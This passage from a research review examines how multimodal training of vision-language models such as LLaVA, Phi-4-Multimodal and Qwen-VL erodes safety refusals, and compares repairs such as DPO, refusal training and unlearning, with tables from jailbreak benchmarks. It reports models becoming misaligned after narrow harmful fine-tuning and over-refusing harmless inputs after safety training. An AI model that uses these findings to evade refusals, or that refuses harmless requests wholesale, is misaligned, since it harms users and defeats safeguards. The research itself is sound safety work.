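An untrained projector is the most direct control, because its output is at least as unfamiliar as a trained projector's and it has learned nothing. Its vectors may be much longer or shorter than the trained projector's, which could by itself affect refusals, so they need to match the trained ones in length and spread. They should not share the trained projector's average, c, because c is suspected of acting as a prompt. Placing c alone at every image position would test that directly.

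Adding noise to the photograph is not an adequate substitute. The noisy and blank pictures that Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA went through the trained projector like any other image, so they still reached the language model with c included. Their finding that the content of the picture hardly mattered is therefore as compatible with a learned prompt as with unfamiliar inputs. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' finding that small, large and multiple blank images all push a model in the same direction.

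A language model that receives 576 meaningless vectors may ramble, so the experimenter would again have to count nonsensical responses separately. It would also be worthwhile to save the projector every few hundred training steps and test each copy. If refusals weaken as the projector gets better at eliciting answers, while its output moves no further from the word embeddings, the cause is more likely to be what the projector has learned than the unfamiliarity of its output.

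### What freezing costs

The frozen backbone in *VILA* did so badly on image tasks that hardly any developers would freeze a backbone for safety if that result were typical. Later results suggest that the loss in performance depends on the design and on how much developers add around the backbone.

The layers Meta inserted into the 405B version of Llama 3 have about 100 billion weights, roughly a quarter as many as the language model itself. The combined model scored 92.6 on questions about scanned documents and 85.8 on questions about charts, level with GPT-4o's 92.8 and 85.7. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, it scored 64.5 to GPT-4o's 69.1. So a model with a frozen backbone could nearly match the best models of 2024, but it needed extra weights, extra computation for every image and billions of training pairs.

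Iskandar and colleagues got good results with much less computation. They trained each model for 16 hours on one graphics processor, updating either the projector alone or the projector together with LoRA matrices in the backbone. Training only the projector was about twice as fast, and the resulting models were usually more accurate at naming objects after the same number of hours. With Llama 3.1 8B as the frozen backbone, the model correctly named 62.0% of the objects in one test, compared with 54.9% for PointLLM-7B, an earlier model whose developers did train the backbone.

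Naming and describing single objects is a narrow task, however, and the encoder had already learned to match shapes with words and pictures. When the two methods were compared after the same number of training examples instead of the same number of hours, joint training did better on one of the two naming tests. Training the backbone may still be better for tasks that require more from it, such as reasoning about several images at once.

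Joint training, the alternative to freezing, also reduced the models' abilities. It cut Llama 3.1's score on grade-school mathematics from 87.0% to 0.6% and on following instructions from 72.5% to 10.4%, because the model could no longer write coherent answers to open questions. Qwen3.5-9B lost nothing in mathematics but fell from 83.6% to 67.8% on instructions. Iskandar and colleagues did little to tune their training settings, and a more careful developer would surely avoid the collapse in Llama. The frozen backbones needed no such care because their scores on text could not change.

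Iskandar and colleagues removed the LoRA matrices from the jointly trained models, leaving the trained projector attached to the original backbone. Accuracy generally fell, but some scores still beat PointLLM's. Much of the accuracy apparently comes from the projector, even when the backbone is trained alongside it. If projectors can act as learned prompts, they may also account for part of the lost safety in models like LLaVA, and comparing backbone weights would not reveal that part.

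## What happens when some or all weights are trained

So far, the number of weights trained has been a poor guide to how much safety a multimodal model loses. Researchers can compare models because developers train anything from a small set of added weights to the whole backbone. If multimodal training erases refusals by changing the backbone's weights, changing more weights should erase more refusals.

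### What LoRA changes

LoRA keeps an original weight matrix W fixed, and the model computes with

W′ = W + BA

If W is an m by n matrix, then B is m by r and A is r by n, where r is the rank, which developers set far below m and n. Full fine-tuning adjusts all mn numbers in W, while LoRA adjusts only the (m + n)r numbers in A and B, as Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) explain in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*. Many of the matrices in a 7-billion-weight Llama backbone are 4,096 by 4,096. For each of them, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers, and LoRA at rank 128 trains 1,048,576, one sixteenth as many.

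LoRA trains fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, but it can still alter almost every weight in the backbone, because the product BA has the same dimensions as W and nearly all its entries are usually nonzero. The rank restricts the change to r directions but doesn't limit its size. LoRA runs also tend to take larger steps. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA, ten times the rate that Lee and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had found that larger steps generally do more damage to refusals.

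### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with both methods on the same data. They then repeated the training without the 247 samples that Llama Guard had flagged as harmful. The table gives unsafe rates, in percent, for text-only inputs.

| Model | AdvBench, 7B | With jailbreak, 7B | XSTest unsafe, 7B | AdvBench, 13B | With jailbreak, 13B | XSTest unsafe, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
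| Vicuna (backbone) | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 |
| LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 4.42 | 82.69 | 14.5 |
| Full, cleaned data | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.5 |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 0.96 | 63.27 | 10.5 |

On the original data, the LoRA model was less safe than the fully fine-tuned model in all six comparisons, which surprised Zong and colleagues because LoRA trains far fewer parameters. On the cleaned data, LoRA was less safe in three comparisons and safer in three. The two 7B models differed by one AdvBench request, and both were still less safe than Vicuna.

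Zong and colleagues think LoRA absorbed more from the few harmful samples because it learns more from a small amount of data than full fine-tuning does. The cleaned-data results fit this explanation. Removing the samples undid nearly two thirds of the 7B LoRA model's loss of safety on AdvBench, but only about a fifth of the fully fine-tuned model's.

The effect is still large for samples that made up less than 0.04% of the data. The six comparisons also come from only two pairs of models, so one unlucky training run could explain several of them. Removing 247 harmless samples instead, and training each version several times, would show how much the results vary by chance.

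Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) claim the opposite in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, writing that the loss of safety grows when developers train a larger portion of the weights. They cite one source, *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the HADES test. Li, Guo and colleagues sent the test's 750 requests to each model as text alone, with a blank image, and with the matching harmful photograph, and also sent the text to the original backbones. A judge model scored the replies, and the figures are again unsafe rates in percent.

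| Model | Backbone in multimodal training | Original backbone, text | Text | Blank image | Harmful photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fully trained | 28.93 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 68.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LoRA | 28.93 | 26.67 | 51.73 | 62.80 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | LoRA | 0.13 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 43.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Frozen | 0.13 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 23.47 |

The two LLaVA models are the only matched pair, and they are level on text. When a harmful photograph came with the requests, the fully trained model answered 40 more of the 750 than the other did. That is weak evidence for a general rule. Yang and colleagues at UCLA measured 68.3% for their own LoRA-trained LLaVA on HADES requests with web pictures, almost the same as the figure for the fully trained model here. Changing the training run and the judge evidently matters as much as changing the training method.

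The gap between MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4 is much wider. Both use Llama-2-Chat 7B, but they differ in their training data and how they pass images to the backbone, and MiniGPT-4's trouble with following instructions may have kept its unsafe rate down. MiniGPT-4's frozen backbone should answer text exactly as Llama-2-Chat does, yet it answered about 20 more of the 750 requests, presumably because of a different prompt template. This difference is a rough indication of the measurement error, and some of MiniGPT-v2's increase on text may have the same cause.

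Adding a blank image raised MiniGPT-v2's unsafe rate by 25 points and MiniGPT-4's by only 6. It raised LLaVA's by 28 points after full fine-tuning and 25 after LoRA. If the MiniGPT comparison is roughly right, training the backbone at all makes a model much more sensitive to whether an image is present, and full fine-tuning adds little beyond LoRA.

Work on text-only models doesn't clearly favour LoRA or full fine-tuning. *SaLoRA* (2025) found that LoRA at ranks 16 and 32 weakened refusals even when the training data contained nothing harmful. When *Safe LoRA* (2024) trained Llama-2-Chat on openly harmful text, full fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score by only 0.1 more than LoRA did.

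### Raising the rank

Varying the rank changes the number of trained weights while keeping the method the same. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* tested ranks from 8 to 256 on Gemma3-4B, a small multimodal model from Google. The training data paired photographs of faces with questions and racist answers. The model then answered ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, 150 in text and 250 about pictures. It gave three replies to each question, and a judge model scored the worst one from 0 to 100 for misalignment.

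The average score on questions with images rose from 39.12 at rank 8 to 70.71 at rank 128, but only to 71.38 at rank 256. On text, it rose from near zero at rank 8 to 41.19 at rank 128, so at higher ranks the harm was no longer mostly limited to questions with images.

This looks like good evidence that training more weights does more damage, but the higher ranks may also have produced larger changes. LoRA implementations usually multiply BA by α/r, where α is a constant the developer chooses. The researchers set α equal to r, so the multiplier was 1 at every rank. BA is a sum of r components, so without a smaller multiplier at higher ranks, the extra components can add up to a bigger change. The gap between text and images is uncertain too, because the two tests used different questions and the researchers also applied LoRA to the image encoder.

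The result is hard to apply to ordinary multimodal training because the training answers were deliberately harmful. A model that learned them well became misaligned, so a model with more trainable weights could be expected to become more misaligned. When the training data are helpful answers about photographs, weaker refusals are a side effect, and there is no particular reason to expect them to depend on the number of trainable weights in the same way.

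The study is more relevant to the 247 flagged samples in LLaVA's data. When only 10% of the training examples were harmful, still a far larger share than in LLaVA's data, the score on questions with pictures rose from 1.37 to 39.12. The paper gives the same score and margin of error for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.

### Which layers change

Lee and colleagues tested whether it matters where the weights change by repeating their multimodal training of Llama-2 Chat 7B with different groups of its 32 layers frozen. The unsafe rates below are percentages, and ability is the average score on three tests of image understanding.

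| Frozen layers | Unsafe rate, text | Unsafe rate, images | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the unsafe rate on text by 17 points without reducing ability. Freezing layers 15 to 31 kept nearly twice as many layers unchanged, but the model was slightly less safe than with no layers frozen. This doesn't fit well with the idea that safety depends on how many weights change. Perhaps the layers still being trained, which included layers 6 to 14, had to change more to make up for the frozen ones. The small increases in the unsafe rate could also be due to chance, since Lee and colleagues report two unsafe rates on text for the fully trained model that differ by about 4 points.

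Even with layers 6 to 14 frozen, the text rate was about four times the original backbone's 10.4%. A frozen layer can still behave differently because it receives activations from the trained layers below it. The trained layers above it can also override a refusal that it has started.

The model with layers 6 to 14 frozen still answered more than nine in ten harmful requests with images, even though freezing those layers helped protect its refusals of text. This suggests that the loss on images isn't just the loss on text carried over. Lee and colleagues conclude that the safety knowledge in the original model mostly concerns text. On this reading, training weakens the model's refusals of text, and images often fail to trigger the refusals that remain. Freezing the right layers limits the damage from training, but it can't teach the model to refuse harmful requests with images.

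The size of the contrast depends on how it is measured, though. The share of safe replies on images roughly tripled, from 2.7% to 8.5%. In log odds, the improvement was 1.21 on images and 0.70 on text, so freezing arguably helped more with images. A repeat with Vicuna showed the same pattern, with the share of requests answered falling from 58.7% to 47.6% on text and from 97.3% to 93.7% on images. The better evidence for two losses is that the same weights answered 41.3% of the text requests and 91.5% of the image requests, although the requests themselves were different.

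### Merging weights

Two models with the same architecture can be combined by averaging their weights. Lee and colleagues merged two descendants of their multimodal Llama-2 Chat:

θ_merged = α θ_safe + (1 − α) θ_chat

θ_safe came from further training on VLGuard's pictures and safe answers, and θ_chat from further training on conversations about images. θ_safe had unsafe rates of about 0.7% on both text and images, but it refused 73.2% of harmless questions that sounded alarming, and its ability score had dropped to 42.3. With α at 0.4, the merged model's unsafe rates were 0.31% on text and 0.72% on images, and its ability score was 61.6.

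So a single set of weights can support refusals while keeping most of the ability to use images. In the repeat with Vicuna, merging cut refusals of harmless questions from 92.8% to 31.1% and kept the unsafe rates near 1%, but the ability score was only 49.4, compared with 61.1 before any safety training. Merging evidently works better for some backbones than for others.

Merging is useful to developers but says little about how the safety was lost. Both parent models had been through multimodal training, and the safe one had learned its image refusals from examples. Merging the multimodal model with its original backbone would be more informative:

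θ(λ) = θ_original + λ(θ_retrained − θ_original)

Setting λ = 1 gives the multimodal model, and λ = 0 restores the backbone's language weights. An experimenter could lower λ gradually and measure the unsafe rates on text and on images. If forgetting is the main cause, both should fall. If images don't trigger refusals, the text rate should fall while the image rate stays high for as long as the model can still interpret images. Lee and colleagues did not try this combination.

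### Adapters that switch off

With LoRA, the same experiment only requires multiplying BA by λ. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal uses the two extremes in normal operation. Its backbone is Phi-4-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, which Microsoft froze after its text training. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes two sets of LoRA matrices, or adapters, one for images and one for speech. The model adds an adapter only when the input calls for it:

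W′ = W + sBA

Here s is 0 for plain text and 1 when the relevant kind of input is present. The adapters are fairly large, with 460 million weights for speech and 370 million for images. The speech adapter has rank 320, so for a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix it trains about a fifth as many weights as full fine-tuning would.

The speech adapter was necessary for following spoken instructions as well as for accuracy. Microsoft first trained the speech encoder and projector with the backbone frozen and no adapter, and the resulting model could only transcribe. In the next stage, Microsoft trained the adapter and projector together, and the model learned to follow spoken instructions. The finished model also did well on image tasks, averaging 72.0 across 15 tests, compared with 73.3 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

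With both adapters off, Phi-4-Multimodal runs on the original weights and should be as safe on plain text as Phi-4-Mini, but Microsoft's tests found small differences. With known jailbreaks, 2.25% of Phi-4-Multimodal's replies were harmful, against 1.25% for Phi-4-Mini. Phi-4-Multimodal also refused 26.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, against 20.8% for Phi-4-Mini, and its rate of harmful replies was higher in all seven non-English languages tested. Microsoft doesn't explain the differences, but random variation would probably not make Phi-4-Multimodal worse every time, so a different prompt template or version of the backbone may be responsible.

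The protection from the original weights ends as soon as the user attaches an image or audio. Even a blank picture switches on the image adapter, so the text of the request also passes through changed weights. The model's safety on images and speech therefore has to come from further training. Microsoft included safety examples in the image data and turned its text safety data into synthetic speech for the audio training.

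That training seems to have worked fairly well. Harmful content appeared in 3.25% of replies to spoken prompts, compared with 4% for text. On VLGuard, where 10 is safest, the model scored 8.91, about the same as GPT-4V's 8.90 and well above LLaVA-1.6's 5.62. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic replies to spoken prompts than to the same prompts in text, though the difference was not large. But Microsoft published no results for adapters trained without safety data, so we cannot tell how many refusals the model would have lost without it.

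Separate adapters can also leave gaps in safety. When someone asks a spoken question about a picture, the model uses the image adapter, so whatever the speech adapter learned about refusing doesn't apply. Microsoft's published safety tests cover speech alone and pictures with written text, but not speech and pictures together.

A model like this would be unusually good for separating the two causes, because an experimenter can change the weights while keeping the requests, template, projector and everything else the same. Sending harmful text with the image adapter forced on, and then off, would measure the effect of the weights. Sending a picture with the adapter off would give the missing rate, R(original, image), as long as the model could still understand the picture. Iskandar and colleagues removed LoRA matrices to test how well their models could still name objects, and repeating that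 test with harmful requests would need no new training.

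## Which safety training repairs which loss

Researchers can also tell the two causes apart by trying to repair the damage. If multimodal training only overwrote the weights that produce refusals, safety training on text should restore refusals for every kind of input, because every input passes through the same backbone. If the original safety training never covered images, more text should do little for image inputs, but training on examples of harmful images should help. Success with image data is consistent with both causes, so testing whether text-only training carries over to images is more informative.

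### Text and image data compared

Lee and colleagues tried both kinds of data, using VLGuard's pictures with Llama-2 Chat 7B and preference data with Tulu-2 7B, which has the same architecture but had received only supervised fine-tuning. The image-text preferences came from a collection Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *SPA-VL* (2024). The table gives unsafe rates and the share of harmless XSTest questions refused, all in percent.

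| Multimodal model | Safety training | Unsafe, text | Unsafe, images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 | None | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| Tulu-2 | Text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| Tulu-2 | Image-text preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama-2 Chat | None | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2 Chat | VLGuard, mixed into multimodal training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Llama-2 Chat | VLGuard, after multimodal training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |

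The preference training was direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before this training, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability compared with the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to p₀.

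Training on text preferences cut Tulu-2's unsafe rate by 23.8 points on text but only 4.6 on images, as the out-of-distribution account predicts. But the image rate started near 100%, and the improvements are much closer in log odds, at 0.97 on text and 0.74 on images. The model also still answered 41% of the harmful text requests after training, so the experiment can't show whether fully restoring refusals on text would be enough to restore them on images.

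Training on image-text preferences made the model far safer on images, and safer on text than training on text preferences had. (The 19.5% figure may be an error, since the two component scores imply about 23% if they are weighted as in the other rows.) The two datasets contain different requests, so the difference in results may reflect the requests as well as the kind of input.

Mixing VLGuard into Llama-2 Chat's multimodal training made the model very safe on images but not much safer on text, the opposite of what training on text preferences did. These results would be hard to explain if refusing were a single skill that a model either keeps or forgets.

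However, the text average mostly reflects jailbreak prompts. On SorryBench's plainer requests, the rate was 15.8% with VLGuard, 26.2% without it and 6.5% for the original backbone, so the image data prevented about half of the loss. When Lee and colleagues used the same data after multimodal training, the text average fell to 0.7%. Image data can evidently repair refusals of text, but how well they do so depends heavily on when they are used.

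Perhaps the many helpful answers in the mixed training taught the model to refuse only when a request resembled those in VLGuard. The mixed model's results on images fit this idea. It answered at most 0.4% of the requests in two of the three image tests, but 39.5% in SIUO, where the picture and the words are dangerous only in combination.

### Refusing harmless requests

The most complete repair in the table also led to the most refusals of harmless questions. It produced the safe model that Lee and colleagues later used for merging. Almost all of that model's drop on the image tests came from MME, where its score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. Its other two scores fell by no more than about 5 points.

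XSTest contains only text, so it can miss refusals of harmless pictures. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured such refusals in LLaVA-CoT, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Training on VLGuard cut the model's unsafe rate from 58.1% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless inputs with sensitive-looking words or images rose from 30.7% to 97.4%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, whose refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.0% to 95.0% after the same training.

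LLaVA-CoT's d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests, rose only from 0.30 to 0.63 if every safe reply counts as a refusal. The model had mostly learned to refuse anything that looked sensitive. That could lower the unsafe rate whether the original safety loss came from overwritten weights or unfamiliar inputs, so the low rate is weak evidence for either cause.

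Better training data can reduce this drawback. Yousaf and colleagues guided LLaVA-CoT to write its own safe reasoning and answers, then trained it on the results. The trained model had an unsafe rate of 1.7% and refused 55.9% of the harmless inputs, for a d′ of 1.97. It distinguished harmful from harmless inputs much better, but refusing more than half of the harmless ones would still frustrate users.

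### Training the projector as well

SPA-VL has 93,258 training examples, each with a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Twelve models generated the answers, and GPT-4V chose the preferred one in each pair based on harmlessness and helpfulness.

Zhang and colleagues used these preferences to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. With 30,000 examples, DPO cut its unsafe rate on AdvBench's text requests from 98.08% to 0%, and its average on MM-SafetyBench from 20.54% to 0.60%. The 98.08% figure is puzzling because Zong and colleagues found only 6.45% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same kind of request. A different prompt template may explain the gap, so the drop on AdvBench doesn't show how much forgotten safety the training restored.

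The first 1,000 examples had little effect, leaving the rates at 91.54% and 18.75%. With 5,000 examples, the rates dropped to 10.00% and 4.46%. Guo and colleagues had restored a text model's refusals with ten examples, so 5,000 is a lot for a model whose refusals supposedly survived in its weights. But the training methods were very different, and preference training may have made smaller changes to the weights.

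Those runs trained the projector and the backbone together. Zhang and colleagues also trained the backbone alone on 30,000 examples, and the results on text hardly changed. On pictures combined with printed words, the unsafe rate was 5.36% without projector training and 1.19% with it. They suggest that training the projector helps the model detect harmful content in images.

The effect is small. The percentages correspond to nine and two answers out of 168, and with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, training the projector raised the rate on the same test from 1.79% to 2.98%. The result with the projector frozen is more useful for telling the causes apart. Training only the backbone still cut the MM-SafetyBench average to 1.64%, so a backbone can learn to refuse from the image vectors it already receives.

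### Repairing images with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, got a very different result from text-only training. They used unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular outputs. Their method minimises

−0.5 ℓ(x_h, y_h) + ℓ(x_h, y_r) + KL[F₀(x_n) ‖ F(x_n)]

Here x_h is a harmful request, y_h is a harmful answer and y_r is a refusal. The loss ℓ(x, y) is the negative log probability that the model answers x with y. The first term makes harmful answers less likely, and the second teaches the model to refuse. The third keeps the new model F's predictions on harmless prompts x_n close to those of the original model F₀.

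The researchers trained LoRA matrices in the backbone and left the encoder and projector unchanged. For comparison, they tried unlearning with image-text data and ordinary refusal training, which has no term pushing the model away from harmful answers. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rates in percent, as judged by Llama Guard. The last two columns show results on tests that combine images and text.

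| Training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning, text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Refusal training, FigStep images | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Refusal training, JailBreakV images | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Text unlearning beat every kind of image training on both image tests. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, it also cut the rates from 54.9% to 2.1% and from 40.7% to 1.6%. Text unlearning took about 2.2 hours, compared with roughly 14 for training with images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed, at 68.5%. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore concluded that collecting image data for unlearning had no added benefit.

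That conclusion goes too far, because the kind of data changed along with the method. Ordinary refusal training hardly worked with FigStep, which uses only printed requests, but worked well with JailBreakV, which draws on eight sources. Chakraborty and colleagues never tried unlearning with the broader image collection, or refusal training with text alone.

In a replication, *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied text unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the model then produced repetitive output and scored 0 on two general tests. A model in that state will rarely give a harmful answer simply because its output is rarely useful. A gentler version of text unlearning avoided these failures and still produced safe replies to at least 91% of requests in three image-text tests.

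### Unlearning in three designs

*One Modality to Forget Them All* applied the same three-part loss to LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS and measured transfer in both directions. It trained on harmful text and tested on FigStep's images, then trained on harmful image-text requests and tested on 72 text prompts. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training. "Unsafe" is a judge model's verdict, and "not refused" counts replies without a stock refusal phrase.

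| Model | Text to images, unsafe | Text to images, not refused | Images to text, unsafe | Images to text, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8 → 0.4 | 85.6 → 0.9 | 36.1 → 13.9 | 73.6 → 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4 → 0.0 | 96.6 → 4.4 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 95.2 → 3.1 |
| IDEFICS | 0.3 → 0.0 | 92.6 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 9.7 | 100.0 → 31.9 |

Text unlearning transferred to images in all three designs. After this training, the study tested ordinary ability only with text questions, on which LLaVA's score fell from 10.5% to 8.5%. It did not test the models on harmless pictures, so the results don't rule out that the models learned to refuse pictures in general.

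Transfer from images to text was weaker in LLaVA and IDEFICS than in InstructBLIP. The researchers attribute the difference to fusion, the way each design combines images with text. They think the Q-Former's 32 vectors tie the two kinds of input closely together in InstructBLIP, while LLaVA's backbone may learn to process image vectors separately from words. In IDEFICS, training may not reach all the connections in the inserted layers.

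This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model of each design. IDEFICS also gave very different results in what appear to be two runs of the same experiment. After image unlearning, it failed to refuse 31.9% of text requests in one run and 4.2% in the other. A difference that large could change the ranking of the designs.

The study also trained one component at a time on harmful image-text requests. Training only the encoder or the projector left LLaVA's responses to text exactly as unsafe as before. The study concludes that the harmful behaviour lies in the backbone, but text requests don't pass through the encoder or projector, so training those components could not have changed the responses.

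Training only LLaVA's projector cut its unsafe rate on images from 51.1% to 36.3%, while training only the backbone cut it to 1.9%. In IDEFICS, which uses gated cross-attention, training only the fusion layers cut the rate on images from 28.5% to 6.5% and left the rate on text unchanged. Developers using this architecture may therefore be able to teach image refusals without changing the backbone. The same approach failed in InstructBLIP, where the judged unsafe rate rose from 26.9% to 38.0%.

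Text unlearning worked less well on a more varied set of images with harmful requests written in them. The models failed to refuse 57.7% to 69.2% of these requests. The judge rated 16.3% of LLaVA's replies as unsafe, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's. The study doesn't report rates for these images before unlearning, so it isn't clear how much unlearning helped.

The two scores differ so much partly because, after unlearning, a model sometimes neither answers nor refuses. One version of LLaVA trained on harmful images responded to some harmful text prompts by repeating the question or saying over and over that it didn't understand. The judge also missed harmful replies, including 74% of those after unlearning that human raters considered unsafe. In a sample from the safety tests, the raters judged 60.3% of replies unsafe before unlearning and 24.1% afterwards, a substantial improvement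 but still far above the near-zero rates in the table.

### Harmful words and harmful pictures

Whether the harm is in the text or the picture explains much of the conflict between these studies. Hu and colleagues found that in most image-text tests, the text alone reveals the danger. They define this "leakage" as a safety judge reaching the same verdict with and without the picture. In four common tests, removing the picture changed the share judged harmful by less than 1 percentage point.

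VLSafe, which Liu and colleagues used in their blank-image experiment, is one of those tests. After text-only refusal training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe replies on it rose from 25.3% to 99.6%, compared with 96.0% after training on images. So text training can repair refusals that fail when a picture accompanies harmful words. This fits the weight-forgetting account, but the out-of-distribution account can explain it too. Images may weaken the model's tendency to refuse by a certain amount, and text training may strengthen that tendency enough that the model still refuses.

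Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, which pairs 2,241 pictures with harmless-sounding questions that are risky only when combined with the picture. A reply counts as safe if it refuses or gives an adequate warning. The figures are percentages of safe replies.

| Model | No added training | Text refusal training | Image refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
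| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

Image training now has an advantage, as the out-of-distribution account predicts. But in Qwen2-VL, text training produced about 83% of the improvement that image training did, which is surprisingly good transfer. Qwen2-VL may represent images in a way that helps text training carry over to them, or it may have started giving warnings whatever the picture showed. Asking the same questions with harmless pictures would distinguish these possibilities.

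Much of the failure on VLSBench may not be a loss. When Hu and colleagues gave captions and questions to text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied safely to 22.0% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 33.5%. These models had no multimodal training, and the input was ordinary text. They apparently weren't good at noticing when a harmless-sounding question becomes dangerous in context, so multimodal training had little of this skill to erase.

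LLaVA can detect more safety risks than its usual replies suggest. Adding a written safety instruction to the prompt raised its share of safe replies on part of VLSBench to 44.5%, more than any of the training methods achieved on the full test. In Yousaf and colleagues' experiment, a simpler instruction cut LLaVA-CoT's unsafe rate from 55.6% to 0% for harmful requests in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the requests appeared inside images. The text test ran without the model's multimodal reasoning mode, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable.

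### Removing answers and broadening the data

Unlearning might transfer better than refusal training because it acts on the answer. A harmful answer is made of words even when the request includes a picture, so a model that has become unlikely to produce those words doesn't need to recognise the danger in the picture. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise argue that models trained to refuse tend to memorise particular requests. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that models trained to refuse harmful image-text requests relied partly on surface wording, and that unlearning cut unnecessary refusals by more than 84%.

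Hu and colleagues' results give this explanation only limited support. On VLSafe, text refusal training did as well as text unlearning. On VLSBench, where the danger is only in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe replies 14.0% of the time after text refusal training and 11.7% after the gentler form of text unlearning, so removing harmful answers offered no advantage. The method Chakraborty and colleagues used also trains refusals directly, so we can't attribute all of its success to removing harmful answers.

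Breadth of training data seems to matter with either method. Zhang and colleagues compared training sets of about 10,000 preferences whose answers came from different groups of models. With answers from all 12 models, the unsafe rate on AdvBench was 0.58%, compared with 32.5% when the answers came only from the three safest. On MM-SafetyBench, the rates were 2.53% and 9.67%. A narrow image collection can therefore easily do worse than a broad text collection, even if images would work better with the same coverage.

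In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) create image training data from the text collection. They start with the vectors the image encoder produces for a blank image and adjust them until the frozen model describes a chosen harmful object or activity. They then replace the harmful phrase in a text request with "this product" or "this activity" and train the model to refuse the request paired with the adjusted vectors. They report that the method significantly improves safety on images, video and audio. It could also provide the missing controlled comparison, with one model trained on the original text and another on the same requests with the harm moved into image vectors.

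## How current models refuse when shown images, and what their activations reveal

Much of the evidence about images and lost refusals comes from LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Newer models respond to images quite differently. Li and colleagues tested their 472 harmful aims on ten openly available models with 2 to 32 billion weights. Each question was harmful, safe or neutral (asking for the steps of the activity shown), and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives some of the refusal rates, in percent. A "printed request" is an image of the harmful question as text.

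| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, blank image | Harmful question, harmful image | Neutral question, harmful image | Neutral question, printed request | Safe question, harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 25.4 |
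| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 3.5 |

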